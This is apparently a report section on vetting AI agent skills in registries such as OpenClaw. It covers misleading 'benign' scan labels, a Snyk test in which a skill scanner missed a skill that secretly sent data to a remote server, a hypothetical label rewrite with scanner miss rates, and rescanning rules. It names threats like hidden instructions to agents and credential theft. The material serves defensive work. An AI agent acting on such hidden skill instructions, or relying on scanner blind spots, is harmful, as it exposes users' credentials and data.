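### OpenClaw's warning and its automatic approvals

In February 2026, OpenClaw warned users that a clean scan doesn't make a skill safe, and advised them to review the permissions a skill requests and to start with publishers they trust. At the time, though, a "benign" verdict was enough for OpenClaw to approve a skill automatically, and its approval rule required neither check. The warning appeared in a blog post, while the scan result appeared on every skill's page, where people decide whether to install it.

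OpenClaw has since added more checks, but the mismatch can arise wherever a cautious statement accompanies an automatic rule. If a registry's operators think a clean scan is not enough for skills that can read passwords, they can withhold automatic approval from those skills.

A "benign" label is also easy to read too broadly. *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026), from the security company Snyk, describes a test of Skill Defender, a skill that scans other skills. VirusTotal rated Skill Defender "benign". Snyk gave it a test skill that secretly sent the name of the user's computer to a remote server, and it returned "CLEAN" with no findings. It rated itself "DANGEROUS" with 20 findings because its files contained the suspicious patterns it searches for. Snyk sells a competing scanner, and one test skill can't establish a miss rate, but the case shows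 that a "benign" label is not evidence that a security tool works.

### A rewrite of "Safe, 98% confidence"

Suppose a registry displays "Safe, 98% confidence" for a skill that sorts invoices. The scanner is skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6. The error rates below are the published measurements for that combination. The skill, its findings, the version numbers and the date are invented.

The short label could read: "Incomplete review. No blocking finding in the parts inspected. The scanner could not read one of three scripts, and one finding is unresolved." The full record would contain these entries:

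| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Invoice Sorter 2.4, with the fingerprint of the exact files scanned |
| Inspected | All written instructions, two of three scripts, the requested permissions |
| Not inspected | One encrypted script, the packages that the skill downloads, its behaviour when it runs |
| Threats tested for | Theft of credentials, hidden instructions to the agent, undeclared network access |
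| Threats not tested for | Attacks that wait before they start, malicious code in downloaded packages |
| Scanner | skill-vetter 1.3 with Qwen3.6, prompt version 12, one run on 3 December 2026 |
| Miss rate, all test skills | 62 of 886 malicious skills, or 7.0% (95% interval 5.5–8.9%); researchers built about three quarters of them |
| Miss rate, public registries | 12 of 95 malicious skills, or 13% (7–21%) |
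| Miss rate, SkillSafetyBench | about 109 of 154 malicious skills, or 71% (63–77%) |
| False-alarm rate | 6.3% of 591 harmless skills |
| Unresolved finding | A script sends file names to an outside server, for a reason the scanner could not establish |

The most important change is replacing "safe" with "incomplete". None of the miss rates applies to the encrypted script, because the scanner will certainly miss any threat that is visible only there. If the scanner had read everything and resolved the finding, the label could be "No blocking finding", followed by the date and the main limits of the scan.

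The record gives three miss rates because any one alone would mislead readers. The operator should list first the rate from the test population most similar to its own submissions. Once the operator has its own estimate from audits and planted threats, it should replace that rate with the estimate.

The entry no longer includes the 98% because nothing on the page shows what it refers to. The registry could keep a confidence score if it tested the score on its own traffic. The entry would then read, for example, "Of 1,000 audited passes with this score, 996 were harmless", with an interval and the date of the audit. This amounts to a false omission rate, so it belongs beside the miss rate and can't replace it.

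A public list of gaps could also help attackers by telling them that scanners don't read encrypted scripts, though they can already learn this by running an open-source scanner. For checks that run only on the registry's servers, the registry could publish the general kind of gap and keep the exact limits private. It should still block or hold any skill with unread code, so that knowing about the gap does little to help an attacker.

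### A short label or a fuller record

Most people who install a skill won't read eleven rows of details, and more detail may not help those who do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw explanations of an AI's predictions, but their accuracy did not improve. A long record beneath a green "safe" could reassure people just by looking thorough.

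Giving readers more detail about uncertainty can also lead them to check less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways to show how unsure a language model was. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often. Marking it on the relations between statements led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches.

The result for code review is more mixed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues showed 34 participants real code changes with an AI's advice to accept or reject them. Participants saw the advice alone, with review comments, or with comments and explanations placed in the code.

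Trust was highest with the most detail, at 3.99 out of 5, but agreement with the AI was highest, at 89.2%, with the middle level of detail. The full explanations may have led some people to question the advice. The level of detail didn't significantly affect how long people took. Trust and agreement don't show whether people caught more of the AI's mistakes, so the study doesn't show which version is safest.

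The kind of detail probably matters more than the amount. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering trivia questions with AI help. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. "The scanner could not read one of three scripts" gives similarly specific evidence and suggests an action, whereas "98% confidence" does neither.

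Short labels are also risky because people tend to believe them. Participants in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) kept relying on labels for AI-generated images even though some were wrong. A short label should therefore mention anything that would change the decision to install, usually an unread file, an unresolved finding or an unusually powerful permission.

The fuller record is mainly for a company's security team, an auditor, or a program that decides what employees may install. If the registry publishes the record in a form that software can read, a company can automatically reject every skill with unread code. Outsiders can also use the record to check the registry's claims later.

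None of these experiments tested a scan report like the one above, so a registry should test its own wording. It could show randomly chosen volunteers either the old label or the new one in a test environment, include some malicious skills that the scanner passed, and count how many each group installs. It should also count the harmless skills each group rejects, since a label that scares people away from everything would also lead them to install fewer malicious skills.

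### When to scan again

A pass belongs to one set of files and one version of the scanner. The registry should withdraw it and scan again after any of these events:

- The skill's files change, however small the change. Comparing fingerprints reveals this immediately.
- A package or web page that the skill loads changes. The fingerprint of the skill itself stays the same in this case, so the registry has to track the outside content separately or list it as not inspected.
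- The operator changes the scanner's model, prompt, rules or blocking threshold. The old miss rate no longer applies either.
- Researchers or victims describe a new kind of attack that the earlier scan did not test for.
- The skill changes owner, or another skill from the same publisher turns out to be malicious.
- Someone reports the skill. According to The Hacker News, OpenClaw had given signed-in users a way to flag suspicious skills by February 2026.

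The OpenClaw announcement also promised daily scans of all active skills, to catch any that turn malicious after approval. These scans can pick up new malware signatures and silent changes, but a harmful update can still spread for up to a day before the next scan. Snyk suggests that companies ask what would happen if a trusted skill received a malicious dependency tomorrow. A registry can close the gap between scans by holding each update until it has been scanned.

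Repeating a language-model scan on unchanged files doesn't fix its blind spots, and each run adds another chance of a false alarm. A harmless skill with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each run has a 26% chance of at least one in 30 daily scans. The registry therefore needs a rule for conflicting results, such as sending the skill to a person, and should keep the earlier verdicts. If a new scan finds a threat, the registry must also notify everyone who installed the skill relying on the old pass.
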